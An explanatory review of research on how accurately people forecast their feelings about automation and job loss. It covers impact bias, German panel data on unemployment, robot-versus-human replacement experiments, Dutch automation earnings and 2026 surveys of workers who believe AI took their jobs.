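# How well people's anticipated reactions to automation predict their actual reactions

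## How forecasts of feeling are compared with experience

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. People make such forecasts about automation when they answer survey questions about how they would feel if a machine took their job, software managed them or a chatbot became their companion. All of these things have now happened to many people, and researchers have asked some of them how they feel, so their answers can be compared with the forecasts.

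Suppose a payroll clerk correctly predicts that software will take over the payroll, but also expects to be miserable afterwards. A year after the takeover, the clerk has found work at a school and rates life about as highly as before, so the forecast of misery was wrong.

### The two parts of a forecast

A forecast about automation combines a belief about how likely the event is with a belief about how it will feel, and either can be wrong on its own. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, asked undergraduates awaiting an exam grade what grade they expected and how happy they would be with a lower one. As a group, the students badly overestimated their grades but predicted their feelings quite accurately. About 60% expected a grade in the A range, and 18% got one. The students who had predicted their happiness about a disappointing grade put it at 4.34 on average,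 on a scale from 1 to 9, and later reported 4.04.

A worker's expected loss from automation is the chance of losing the job to a machine multiplied by the fall in life satisfaction that would follow. Suppose a worker puts the chance at 50% and expects a fall of 4 points, for an expected loss of 2 points. If the true chance is 10% and the true fall is 2 points, the expected loss is 0.2 points, a tenth of what the worker feared, and most of the excess comes from overestimating the probability. A low rate of job loss would show that the worker overestimated the chance, but only people who have lost their jobs can report how it feels.

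For the feeling itself, the measure is the prediction error:

prediction error = forecast − outcome

On a scale where higher numbers mean feeling better, a worker who forecasts a 4 out of 10 and later reports a 6 has an error of −2 (forecast minus report), so the forecast was too gloomy. Someone who expects an 8 from life with a chatbot companion and reports a 6.5 has an error of +1.5, which is too rosy. On a scale of sadness or worry, where higher numbers mean feeling worse, researchers have to reverse the sign before interpreting it this way. An average error can mislead because one person's −2 and another's +2 average to zero, although both forecasts were wrong. Careful researchers therefore report the typical size of the error regardless of sign, or the correlation between forecast and outcome, which indicates whether the people who expected to feel worst did feel worst.

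How accurate a forecast appears depends on which kind of feeling people are asked to report. Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Momentary feeling is how someone feels at or just after a given moment. A person without work can enjoy an afternoon and still rate their life low, so a forecast of one is hard to test against a report of the other. Feelings about a particular event can also differ from momentary feelings. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings over several days, some months before and some months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The daily entries did not differ between the two periods, but when asked how they felt about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

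### Three ways of making the comparison

The strongest design follows the same people before and after the event. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, gives the example of kidney patients who predicted that a transplant would raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. A year after the operation, they rated it about 15 points higher than before, so they had overestimated the gain by about 10 points. Researchers have also compared the predicted and actual life satisfaction of German workers who lost their jobs. This design can show each person's error as well as the group's, because it matches each forecast to that person's outcome. It cannot by itself show that the event caused the change, since other things also change over a year. It also requires a rating recorded before the event. The kidney patients later remembered their life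 before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time. If the researchers had relied on those memories, the operation would have seemed more beneficial and the patients' forecasts would have seemed more accurate than they were.

A weaker design compares one group's predictions with another group's experience. In another study that the institute reviews, healthy people predicted that their mood on dialysis would be −0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2. Dialysis patients reported 0.7, so the error was −1.1. The patients expected a mood of 1.2 if they were healthy, whereas healthy people reported 0.8. This design can show that outsiders misjudge a condition, but it doesn't compare anyone's forecast with that same person's later experience, and the two groups may differ in age, money or temperament. In a laboratory, researchers can largely remove such differences by assigning people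 to the groups at random. Some of the error may also come from ignorance of the condition. People who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics are in a good mood 32% of the time, while people with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53%.

The weakest comparison sets an opinion poll beside a separate panel, a survey that returns to the same people over years. Suppose 70% of adults in a poll are worried about automation, while panel members in automated workplaces lose 0.1 points of life satisfaction. Subtracting one number from the other would not give a prediction error. The poll and the panel cover different people, often at different dates, and poll respondents may imagine machines very different from the ones that arrived in the panel members' workplaces. Worry is also a present feeling, which people can have without predicting any particular level of future misery. The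 comparison can still suggest that public alarm is out of proportion, and it is often the only evidence available. Early psychological research had even less to compare, since most researchers recorded people's forecasts but never measured the feelings that followed, according to Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003).

All three designs are open to selection bias, because people who quit, drop out or never join are missing from the reports of experience. For example, 100 warehouse workers might all forecast a life satisfaction of 5 under a new scheduling program. Once it is running, 60 of them are at 6 and 40 are at 3.5, so the average is 5, as forecast. But if the 40 unhappy workers resign before the survey, the remaining 60 report a 6, and the researcher records an error of −1 and wrongly concludes that the workforce was too pessimistic. Studies of AI companions have this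 problem both before and after people start using them, because people who expect to dislike a chatbot seldom try one and people who are disappointed stop. Selection can also make experience look worse than it was, if contented people lose interest in answering surveys. The remedy is to keep surveying people who leave. Where that is impossible, researchers can at least check whether the leavers' forecasts were more pessimistic than those of the people who stayed.

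### Impact bias and its causes

The best-known finding in the field is that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings and for how long. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this the impact bias in *Affective forecasting*. The bias produces a negative prediction error for bad events and a positive one for good events, as with the dialysis and transplant forecasts. People seldom mistake the direction of their reaction, and they know, for example, that a dismissal will hurt and a pay rise will please.

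One proposed cause is focalism, the tendency to think about the event being forecast and little else. A person living through the event also has meals to cook and friends to see. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Their forecasts became more moderate when they first considered what else would fill the following days. Focalism also distorts guesses about whole lives. Americans in the Midwest and in California reported nearly identical life satisfaction, yet people in both regions expected Californians to be about 0.6 points ahead on an 11-point scale because they were thinking about the weather.

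When people forecast their feelings, they also neglect their own capacity to cope. After a setback they look for reasons, revise their aims and find something good in the new situation. In one example from the Happier Lives Institute's review, patients with a reversible ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, had lower life satisfaction than patients whose ostomy was permanent. The institute attributes this to people coming to terms sooner with a condition they cannot change.

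Forecasters also tend to overlook adaptation, the fading of a change in well-being while the new circumstances last, because they picture the first days and assume the following years will feel the same. People adapt partly by coping and partly because their attention drifts back to everyday things. They adapt less to chronic pain and depression, which keep demanding attention. People also sometimes predict too little feeling. In one study, they overestimated how bad they would feel after a break-up in general but underestimated how bad they would feel about it on Valentine's Day. Gloomy forecasts therefore can't all be corrected by the same amount, since how far a forecast overshoots depends partly on how often the new circumstances will draw a person's attention.

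### The dispute over wording

Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers measure it. Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and then ask, "In general, how happy will you feel?" After the event, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people interpret the first question as asking how they will feel about the event. If so, a study of an election, for example, compares a forecast of feelings about the election with a report of overall mood.

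They tested the idea on 394 students before and after the American presidential election of 2008. Supporters of Barack Obama forecast almost the same happiness whether the question was about their feelings in general (7.43 out of 9) or about Obama's victory (7.50). Supporters of John McCain also gave nearly identical answers to the two versions, around 3. After the election, students in both camps who reported their general happiness showed the familiar bias. Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. Forecasts correlated with reports at 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the general one. In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who had answered a general forecasting question said they had taken it to be about the election.

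The exam study went further by changing the wording and measuring the effect. Half of the students answered the usual general question. The other half first answered two more questions, one about their feelings about the grade and one about whether the grade would affect their overall mood, so that they would be unlikely to read the general question as a repeat of either. Among students who then did worse than they had expected, the average error was −1.94 points with the usual wording and −0.63 with the clearer one, a reduction of about two thirds.

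Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked a general question after a delay, forecasts exceeded experience by 0.80 standard deviations, which counts as a large effect (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread). When they asked about the event itself, the gap was 0.37 after a delay and about zero immediately after the event.

Wilson and Gilbert disputed this in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted the claim, classified studies by a faulty scheme, merged experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some of the results. They wrote that the claim had no support once these errors were corrected. Their recalculation raised the gap for questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 after a delay, and from about zero to 0.50 immediately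 afterwards. They also suggested that the extra questions in the exam study may have led students to think about the rest of their lives, which would make the result another case of focalism.

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that the students given the clearer wording had not expected to think about their grade any less than the others. They also ran an experiment on timing. One group read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad the full story would make them feel. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Other groups read the full story. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, not reliably different from the forecast. Those who first answered two questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged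 2.93. Levine and colleagues took this as proof that even a short interruption counts as a delay, which was how they had classified such studies. The results support their opponents' view nearly as well, since the forecasters seem not to have foreseen how quickly the feeling would pass.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general state some time later. They disagree about how much of the overestimate comes from the wording of the questions, and about whether people can foresee how strongly they will feel when the event is on their minds. The pooled studies cannot settle the second point because only seven fall into each of the two disputed categories. The exam experiment is better evidence, and it supports Levine and colleagues on the wording, although a third of the bias remained. But it involved undergraduates and a midterm, and nobody knows whether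 the same proportions hold for the loss of a livelihood. Research on automation should therefore compare a worker's forecast of how it would feel to lose a job to a machine with later feelings about that loss, and a forecast of life satisfaction with later life satisfaction.

### Forecasts about ordinary work

Most of this research concerns events that stand out from daily life, such as elections, grades and illnesses. Kaplan, Winslow and colleagues (2020), in *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, studied ordinary work. They recruited workers in the eastern United States from many industries and asked each to list five tasks for the coming week. On a scale from 1 to 5, the workers predicted how angry, anxious, tired, happy and relaxed they would feel during each task, then rated those feelings on the day they did it. The final data covered 767 tasks done by 214 people.

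The errors were roughly symmetric around zero, with no general tendency to expect tasks to feel worse or better than they did, contrary to the usual pattern. For the negative feelings taken together, 71% of forecasts fell within half a point of the later report, as did 62% for the positive feelings. Individual forecasts missed by an average of 0.53 points for negative feelings and 0.68 for positive ones. The researchers found the same symmetry among 185 students who predicted how they would feel while studying for an exam.

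Selection could have contributed slightly to the result. The final sample leaves out 50 of the 264 people who answered the opening survey and at least one follow-up. The researchers also dropped tasks that did not take place as planned, which would exclude any that workers dreaded and avoided. The dropped tasks made up less than 5% of the total, too few to account for the result.

Workers forecast their rare tasks about as accurately as their frequent ones, so familiarity with the job doesn't seem to explain their accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues think it more likely that tasks produce a mild background feeling, whereas a tenure decision or a diagnosis produces a strong reaction. Their method may also matter, because they asked about a named task both before and after, much as Levine and colleagues did when their students forecast well. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they might have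 found less accuracy if they had asked about work in general, or about emotionally charged events such as dealing with a hostile customer. Losing a job to a machine is surely an emotionally charged event, but a shift under new scheduling software could produce either a mild feeling or a strong reaction.

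## German workers who lost their jobs: predicted and actual life satisfaction

The closest test of how well people foresee life after losing a job comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey that has followed people in Germany since 1984. Participants answer the question "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" on a scale from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). From 1991 to 2004, they next answered "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" on the same scale. For those who stayed in the survey long enough, researchers could compare the forecast with the satisfaction they reported five years later.

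Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared these forecasts with later ratings of life satisfaction for people who had become unemployed, lost a spouse, become disabled, married, separated or divorced. Because both questions ask about life satisfaction and neither mentions the events, the comparison avoids most of the dispute over wording.

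The analysis of unemployment used the first time in the survey that a person under 60 registered as unemployed. It included answers from about 3,200 people in the first year after the job loss and from about 1,700 people five years later. People stayed in the sample whether or not they found new work, because someone who has just lost a job doesn't know whether they will find another in the next five years.

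### Comparing people with their own past

Odermatt and Stutzer did more than subtract each person's later rating from the forecast, because that difference would also reflect optimism or pessimism unrelated to losing a job. Other researchers using the same survey had found that young Germans expect too much of the future and older ones too little, and that East Germans were far too hopeful just after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

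They therefore compared each person's life satisfaction, and separately each person's forecasts, with the same person's answers from more than three years before the job loss. Both comparisons adjust for age, calendar year, region, family circumstances and household income. Because they adjust for income, the results exclude any harm from having less money.

This method calculates prediction error as the change in the forecast minus the change in the later rating, so the result can differ from an ordinary forecast error. Suppose a worker used to predict a life satisfaction of 7.5 and later report a 7. After losing the job, the worker predicts a 6.9 and five years later reports a 6.7. That forecast was 0.2 points too high, but the method gives an error of −0.3 because the forecast fell by 0.6 points and the rating fell by only 0.3. The method measures whether losing a job lowers people's expectations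 more than it lowers their later satisfaction. People who are usually too optimistic could therefore get a negative error by becoming more realistic.

### How much of the recovery people foresaw

In the first year after losing their jobs, people rated their lives 0.818 points lower than they used to. Their forecasts for five years ahead were 0.375 points lower than their earlier forecasts. Five years later, their life satisfaction was 0.161 points below its old level. The prediction error was −0.375 − (−0.161) = −0.214, so people were too pessimistic. This error is small compared with the differences between people, whose ratings in the survey have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. But by the third year, people were already closer to their old level than they had predicted they would be in the sixth.

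To express how much of the recovery people missed, Odermatt and Stutzer assume that a forecast lies somewhere between how a person feels now and how the person will really feel later:

forecast = α × present level + (1 − α) × later level

If α is 0, the forecast is exactly right. If α is 1, the person expects to feel in five years just as they do today. Economists call this pull towards the present projection bias, which the Happier Lives Institute defines as exaggerating how far one's future tastes will resemble one's current ones. In Odermatt and Stutzer's version, α also covers changes in circumstances that the person failed to foresee, such as a new job. Solving the equation for α gives the unforeseen share of the recovery:

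unforeseen share = (predicted five-year effect − actual five-year effect) ÷ (first-year effect − actual five-year effect)

For the newly unemployed, this is (−0.375 + 0.161) ÷ (−0.818 + 0.161) = −0.214 ÷ −0.657 = 33%, so they foresaw about two thirds of their recovery.

The same calculation for people who lost their jobs because a plant closed gives a larger share:

| Change from the person's own earlier level, in points | All newly unemployed | Plant closures |
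|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction in the first year | −0.818 | −1.083 |
| Forecast for five years later | −0.375 | −0.630 |
| Life satisfaction five years later | −0.161 | −0.136 |
| Prediction error | −0.214 | −0.494 |
| Unforeseen share of the recovery | 33% | 52% |

Some unemployed people may have become gloomy first and lost their jobs as a result, for example because they worked badly or quit. They would forecast a bleak future for reasons other than unemployment. Plant closures help test this explanation because workers lose their jobs regardless of their mood. If gloomy people accounted for the average forecasting error, the error should be smaller among workers whose plants closed, but it was more than twice as large.

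Only 358 people in the survey became unemployed because their plant closed, and 210 of them stayed in the sample for at least five years. Given the standard error, the true prediction error could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.2, a range that includes the figure for all the unemployed. Although the closures are good evidence that the result was not caused by gloomy people losing their jobs more often, they are weak evidence that workers in closed plants forecast worse than other unemployed people.

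People's forecasts also stayed low after their satisfaction had recovered. Five years after losing their jobs, people rated their lives 0.161 points below the old level, but their forecasts for the following five years were still 0.368 points below the ones they had made before the job loss. Part of the pessimism right after the loss may therefore be a lasting loss of confidence in the future, as well as a failure to foresee recovery from losing the job.

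### Getting used to unemployment or finding work

People's predictions of their life satisfaction five years after losing a job depend on how likely they think they are to find work, as well as on how satisfied they expect to be with or without it. The survey data did not include people's estimates of that likelihood, so Odermatt and Stutzer tested its role indirectly by looking at people whose situation had not changed.

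If people who are still out of work after five years are more satisfied than they predicted, they have probably adapted to unemployment more than they expected, because they cannot have been too pessimistic about finding a job. People who remained widowed for at least five years had underestimated their ability to adapt. Their prediction error was −0.627, almost the same as the −0.634 for all widowed people. People who remained disabled were also more satisfied than they had predicted, by 0.323 points.

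The life satisfaction of people who remained unemployed showed no recovery over the five years. Their forecasts were, if anything, too optimistic, though the group was so small that the error is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some optimism is also to be expected, because the group includes only people whose hopes of finding work failed. The lack of recovery is more important, because it suggests that the average improved mostly because people went back to work. It also suggests that forecasts proved too gloomy more because people unexpectedly found jobs than because they got used to being jobless.

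An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose that after five years, people who are still unemployed are 0.7 points below their old level of life satisfaction, and people who have found work are 0.1 points below. If one person in ten is still unemployed, the average loss is 0.16 points, about what Odermatt and Stutzer found. Now suppose the newly unemployed know exactly how each situation will feel but think they have a 46% chance of still being out of work. They would forecast a loss of about 0.38 points, close to the average forecast in the study. Their whole error would then come from misjudging the chance of finding a job.

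One difficulty with this explanation is that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of good events. Odermatt and Stutzer point out that the unemployed may well overestimate their chances of finding work, which should have made their forecasts too optimistic. The average forecast would then be too pessimistic only if people underestimated how much better they would feel once they were working again. The survey did not ask about job prospects, so it can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the reassuring result depends on most people finding work again, and it would not hold in a place where they don't.

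### Whether the survey itself produced the error

The survey always asked about future life satisfaction straight after present life satisfaction. People may have anchored on their first answer, adjusting it only a little to predict the future. An unemployed person who had just answered 5 might then predict 6, but would have predicted 7 without rating the present first. This would make forecasts too gloomy after any bad event.

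People who had separated from a spouse rated their lives 0.598 points lower in the first year, yet their forecasts for five years ahead were no lower than before, and after five years they had fully recovered. Evidently, the order of the questions doesn't force people to make forecasts close to their present rating. It may still matter more after a job loss than after a separation, since a person who leaves an unhappy marriage has an obvious reason to expect improvement. Odermatt and Stutzer accept that anchoring on the present rating may be part of how people think about the future, in which case it is a cause of bad forecasts rather than a fault in the survey.

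People may also change how they use the scale. After a hard year, someone might rate an ordinary life an 8 where they once rated it a 7. Their ratings would rise although they felt no better, and an accurate forecast would look too pessimistic. This distorts the comparison only if the change happens during the five years between the forecast and the later rating. If it happens before the first interview after the job loss, both use the same new standard.

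To test whether people's standards had shifted, Odermatt and Stutzer used a question that asked people how satisfied they had been with their lives a year earlier. If their standards had shifted, this rating should differ from the one they gave at the time. The two ratings did not differ significantly for people who had become unemployed or widowed. The test is helpful but not decisive, because people who remember answering 6 last year may give the same answer even if their standards have changed.

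An interviewer's presence could also influence the answers. About a third of respondents filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer, and their prediction errors were similar or larger. The error for unemployment was significantly larger, so people do not seem to have given gloomier answers because an interviewer was present.

People dropping out of the survey does not seem to explain the error either. When Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had given both a forecast and a rating five years later, the error for unemployment stayed about the same size.

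### Forecasts made before the loss

The German workers made all of their forecasts after losing their jobs. They had already felt the loss, some for months, and were predicting how far they would recover. Someone who still has a job and imagines being laid off must also predict how bad they will feel at first. The German results do not show whether people predict this accurately, and surveys about automation are mostly of people who are still employed.

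The closest test of forecasts made beforehand comes from American academics. Assistant professors work for several years before their university decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent post, and those who are denied it usually have to leave. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, wrote to assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and asked how happy they would be in general at various times after getting tenure and after being denied it. They also asked people whose cases the same college had decided in the previous ten years how happy they were. Replies came from 33 people still awaiting the decision, 47 who had got tenure and 20 who had not.

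On a scale from 1 to 7, the assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 in the first five years after missing tenure, but people who had missed it within the last five years reported 4.71. The assistant professors also overestimated how happy they would be if they got tenure, predicting 5.90 against a reported 5.24. Their forecasts for the sixth to tenth years were accurate. They expected a happiness of 4.97 after missing tenure, and those who had missed it that long ago reported 5.23. Like the unemployed Germans, they foresaw that they would recover but expected it to take longer than it actually took people.

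The evidence is thin, though. The reported 4.71 is the average of seven people. Eleven of the 31 people who had missed tenure did not reply, and two more replies from very unhappy people would have lowered the average to about 3.9. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that those who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have cared less. They excluded people who had left before the university considered their case, some of whom may have been the most discouraged. They asked both groups about general happiness, but only the forecasters' question brought tenure to mind, which raises the dispute over wording again.

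Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of the error to "immune neglect", people's neglect of their own capacity to cope. The tenure study cannot show that this was the cause. It also offers little guidance on workers who cannot find another job, because it did not examine what work the unsuccessful academics went on to do.

### How long the harm lasts

People recover from unemployment faster than they expect, but it still harms them for years. In the German survey, the newly unemployed were still measurably less satisfied with their lives after five years than before they lost their jobs, and they were also less satisfied in the years between.

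Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) had already found lasting effects in the same survey, following more than 24,000 people over 15 years. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* tested the theory that everyone has a set point, a personal level of satisfaction they return to after good and bad events. People reacted strongly to unemployment and then moved back towards their earlier level, but on average they did not reach it, even after finding new jobs.

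Lucas and colleagues report that people who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell of unemployment. Odermatt and Stutzer found some signs that these people made smaller prediction errors, although they describe this result as exploratory. People may learn from past unemployment what to expect without finding it easier to bear the next time.

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used West German data from 1984 to 2003 and distinguished between being laid off and being unemployed. It counted as laid off anyone who had lost a job through a dismissal or a plant closure, whether or not they had since found work. For unemployment, it followed people only for as long as they stayed unemployed. The effect of a layoff on life satisfaction faded, and the data were consistent with a complete return to the old level. Life satisfaction stayed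 lower during unemployment, and men showed little sign of adapting.

This fits what Odermatt and Stutzer saw among the long-term unemployed. People can recover from losing a job, but most do not seem to get used to being without one. The studies differ on how fully people recover once they are working again. Clark and colleagues could not rule out a full recovery from a layoff, whereas Lucas and colleagues found that some of the loss in life satisfaction remained. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a study can fail to detect a loss that exists. After plant closures, for example, the remaining loss in Odermatt and Stutzer's figures is too small to distinguish from zero in the sixth year, but is larger and statistically significant in the period after that.

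### Low life satisfaction and ordinary days

All of the German evidence so far concerns how people rate their lives as a whole, but their momentary feelings look different. In *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 people with full-time jobs and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Participants reconstructed the previous day as a diary, from getting up to going to bed. For each activity, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they had felt four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions.

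The employed rated their lives in general at 7.11 on average, while the unemployed gave a much lower average rating of 4.58. To score how people felt during the day, Knabe and colleagues subtracted the average unpleasant feeling from the average pleasant one and weighted each activity by how long it lasted. The employed scored 4.23 and the unemployed 4.24. Two other measures of the day also showed no significant difference. The unemployed spent 17% of their waking time in activities in which their strongest feeling was unpleasant, compared with 15% for the employed.

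The unemployed and the employed scored about the same for their day because two opposite effects cancelled out. The unemployed enjoyed nearly everything less, including meals, television and time with friends. If they had spent their time as the employed did, this would have lowered their score for the day by 0.45 points. But they spent about twice as long socializing and did not have to go to work, which the employed rated among the least pleasant parts of their day. Overall, the difference in how they spent their time raised their score by 0.46 points. On Sundays, when most of the employed were also off work, the employed had the better day.

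The employed were also more likely to have a degree (55%, compared with 14% of the unemployed) and were on average six years older. Only about 15% of the unemployed people approached agreed to take part, and those doing worst may have refused. Because Knabe and colleagues interviewed people only once, they could not show how people's days changed after they lost a job.

Hoang and Knabe's *Time use, unemployment, and well-being* (2021) found many of the same differences in a nationally representative British survey from 2014 and 2015. Unemployed people again rated their lives much lower than employed people did and enjoyed most activities less, but they spent more of their time on enjoyable ones. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe conclude that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when asked to reflect on their lives.

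Workers who expect to be much less satisfied with life while unemployed are therefore probably right, though they would probably be wrong to expect to feel miserable all day. This is an inference from the reports of people already out of work, because Knabe and colleagues did not ask employed people how they thought a day without a job would feel.

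## Losing a job to a machine rather than to a person

The study of German workers singled out layoffs and plant closures but did not otherwise examine why people had lost their jobs. The reason may matter. A clerk might find losing work to a computer program easier or harder than losing it to a new colleague, and might be wrong beforehand about which would be worse.

### Preferences for one's own job and for other people's

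Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni compared losing a job to a robot with losing one to another person in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019). They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

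In the first experiments, participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that the researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge this as outsiders and others to imagine that they were about to lose their own job. Among the outsiders, 67% wanted the firm to hire new people. Reynolds reported in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (2019) that only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job wanted this, while the other 60% preferred to be replaced by a robot.

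In a later study, participants rated how sad, angry or frustrated they would feel if a robot or a new employee replaced a worker. They expected stronger negative feelings about a robot than a new employee when the job was someone else's, but the reverse when the job was their own.

These answers rank two bad events without showing how bad people expect either to be. Someone who expects a life satisfaction of 3 after losing a job to a robot and 2.8 after losing it to a person would prefer the robot, and so would someone who expects 6 and 2. The reversal also suggests that opinion polls may overstate how much people would object to a machine taking their own job, because people who are asked whether machines should replace workers are probably thinking of other people's jobs.

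### Self-worth and the economic future

Granulo and his colleagues explain the reversal by two threats with opposite effects. The first is to self-worth. People compare themselves with other people more than with machines, so losing a job to a new employee feels more like a judgment of their ability. In further experiments, participants rated replacement by a robot as less threatening to their identity. The threat was also smaller when the new employee relied on technology such as AI. This fits the explanation, because much of the new employee's advantage then comes from the technology.

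The second threat, to the person's economic future, is greater when the replacement is a robot. Puntoni told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realize a robot's advantage over them may be permanent. A salesman replaced by a better salesman can still sell for another firm, but if a machine replaces him, other firms may soon buy the same machine.

In the experiments, most people preferred to lose their own job to a robot rather than to a person, because the threat to their self-worth consistently outweighed the economic worry. The economic worry matters more to an outsider, whose self-worth isn't threatened.

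The two threats may also last for different lengths of time. Injured pride is worst at the start, but obsolete skills can keep a person out of work for years, and the life satisfaction of the Germans who stayed unemployed did not recover. People who would rather be replaced by a robot may therefore be choosing the loss that hurts less at first but more years later, and nobody has tested whether they foresee this.

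Most participants only imagined losing a job. The Technical University of Munich reports that the effects also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed, but does not say whether machines had replaced any of them.

Based on the results, Fuchs nevertheless suggests that programs for people who have lost their jobs to robots should put new skills ahead of rebuilding self-esteem. In a passage that the law firm Constangy quotes in *People are weird*, the researchers also speculate that these people will be more willing to retrain than other job seekers, who are often too optimistic. Both ideas are plausible, but they depend on displaced workers feeling roughly as the participants imagined they would.

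### Experiments with AI

No one seems to have retested the reversal with present-day AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes the closest research, five experiments with 850 people. The scenarios included junior programmers losing work to ChatGPT and restaurant servers losing it to robots. Replacement by AI threatened people's sense of control, while replacement by a person threatened their sense of belonging.

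People also spent money differently depending on whether they had lost the job to AI or to a person. Of those replaced by AI, 41.8% chose a product with a large logo, compared with 23.9% of those replaced by a person. Those replaced by AI also gave less to charity, an average of $7.19 compared with $10.30. The same pattern appeared in an experiment where participants actually lost their role partway through a task.

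These results are consistent with Granulo and his colleagues' conclusion that losing a job to a person hurts socially. They also suggest that losing one to a machine hurts, because people feel a loss of control. But shopping choices are an indirect measure of feeling, and losing a role in an experiment does not threaten anyone's ability to pay the rent.

### Workers at Dutch firms that automated

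The best evidence on people who lived through automation at work is about their jobs and income. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch records that link workers to their employers' spending on automation. This spending covers services from outside suppliers for things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. On average, workers at firms that automated lost 9% of one year's earnings over five years, mainly because they worked fewer days. The losses were larger for older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms. Workers at firms that invested in computers had no such losses.

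In an earlier draft under the same title, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) counted a firm as automating in the year when its spending on automation jumped to at least three times its usual share of costs. They compared staff who had been at the firm for at least three years with similar staff at firms that automated five or more years later. Firms that automate tend to grow faster than firms that never do, and this comparison keeps that difference from distorting the result.

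The draft put the total loss at 10% of a year's earnings, or about €4,000. The annual loss grew from about 1% of earnings in the year of the investment to 3% four years later. By then, 12.5% of workers at the automating firms were leaving each year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the whole period, they spent about 13 more days out of work than the comparison group, which averaged 82. Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost pay, and some older workers retired early. A worker who imagines the whole department leaving the week the machines arrive is therefore not forecasting what usually happens in the Netherlands.

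The averages include workers who kept their jobs, so they understate what the displaced workers lost. If automation displaced one worker in ten and left the pay of the other nine unchanged, an average loss of 9% would mean that the displaced worker lost 90% of a year's earnings.

Bessen and colleagues found no strong evidence that automation lowered daily pay among people who had work. This counts somewhat against the fear that a machine makes a person's skills permanently worthless. But the reassurance is weak, because a pay cut for the few who left their firms would barely change an average that includes everyone who stayed. The firms in the main comparison automated between 2003 and 2011, long before today's AI. The researchers had records of workers' pay, jobs and benefits, but not of their life satisfaction.

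### Workers who say AI took their job

Surveys can at least find people who believe that AI replaced them. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 American workers, including 660 unemployed people (Bloomberg Law, *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk*, 2026). When Gallup asked those who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words, only 1% named AI or automation (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, 2026). That is at most about seven people, far too few to show how people feel after losing a job to AI.

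A survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, produced a much higher figure. In July 2026, for its *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), the company surveyed 1,000 American workers who had lost a job in the previous two years through downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts. Employers had told 22% of them that automation had replaced their role. Another 31% suspected AI even though their employer had given a different reason, according to Human Resources Director's *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* (2026).

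Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Gallup counted people who named AI as the main cause without being prompted, while Resume Genius counted anyone who thought it had contributed. Gallup's figure also leaves out people who had already found new work. Neither survey is a good guide to how many layoffs AI causes.

The Resume Genius survey comes closer to measuring feelings. In it, 86% of the laid-off workers said the experience had permanently changed their view of job security and employer loyalty. That figure combines all causes of layoff, so it can't show whether people who blamed AI took it harder. Calling the change permanent is also partly a forecast, and 39% of the respondents had lost their job within the previous six months.

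### When people blame the wrong cause

Employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons, or made early in the hope of savings that AI has yet to deliver. The research firm Forrester calls this "AI-washing" (Fortune, *AI washing and forever layoffs*, 2026). In a Harris Poll for the career-services company INTOO, nearly 70% of workers thought that employers often use "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs (Slack-Jorgensen, *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse*, 2026).

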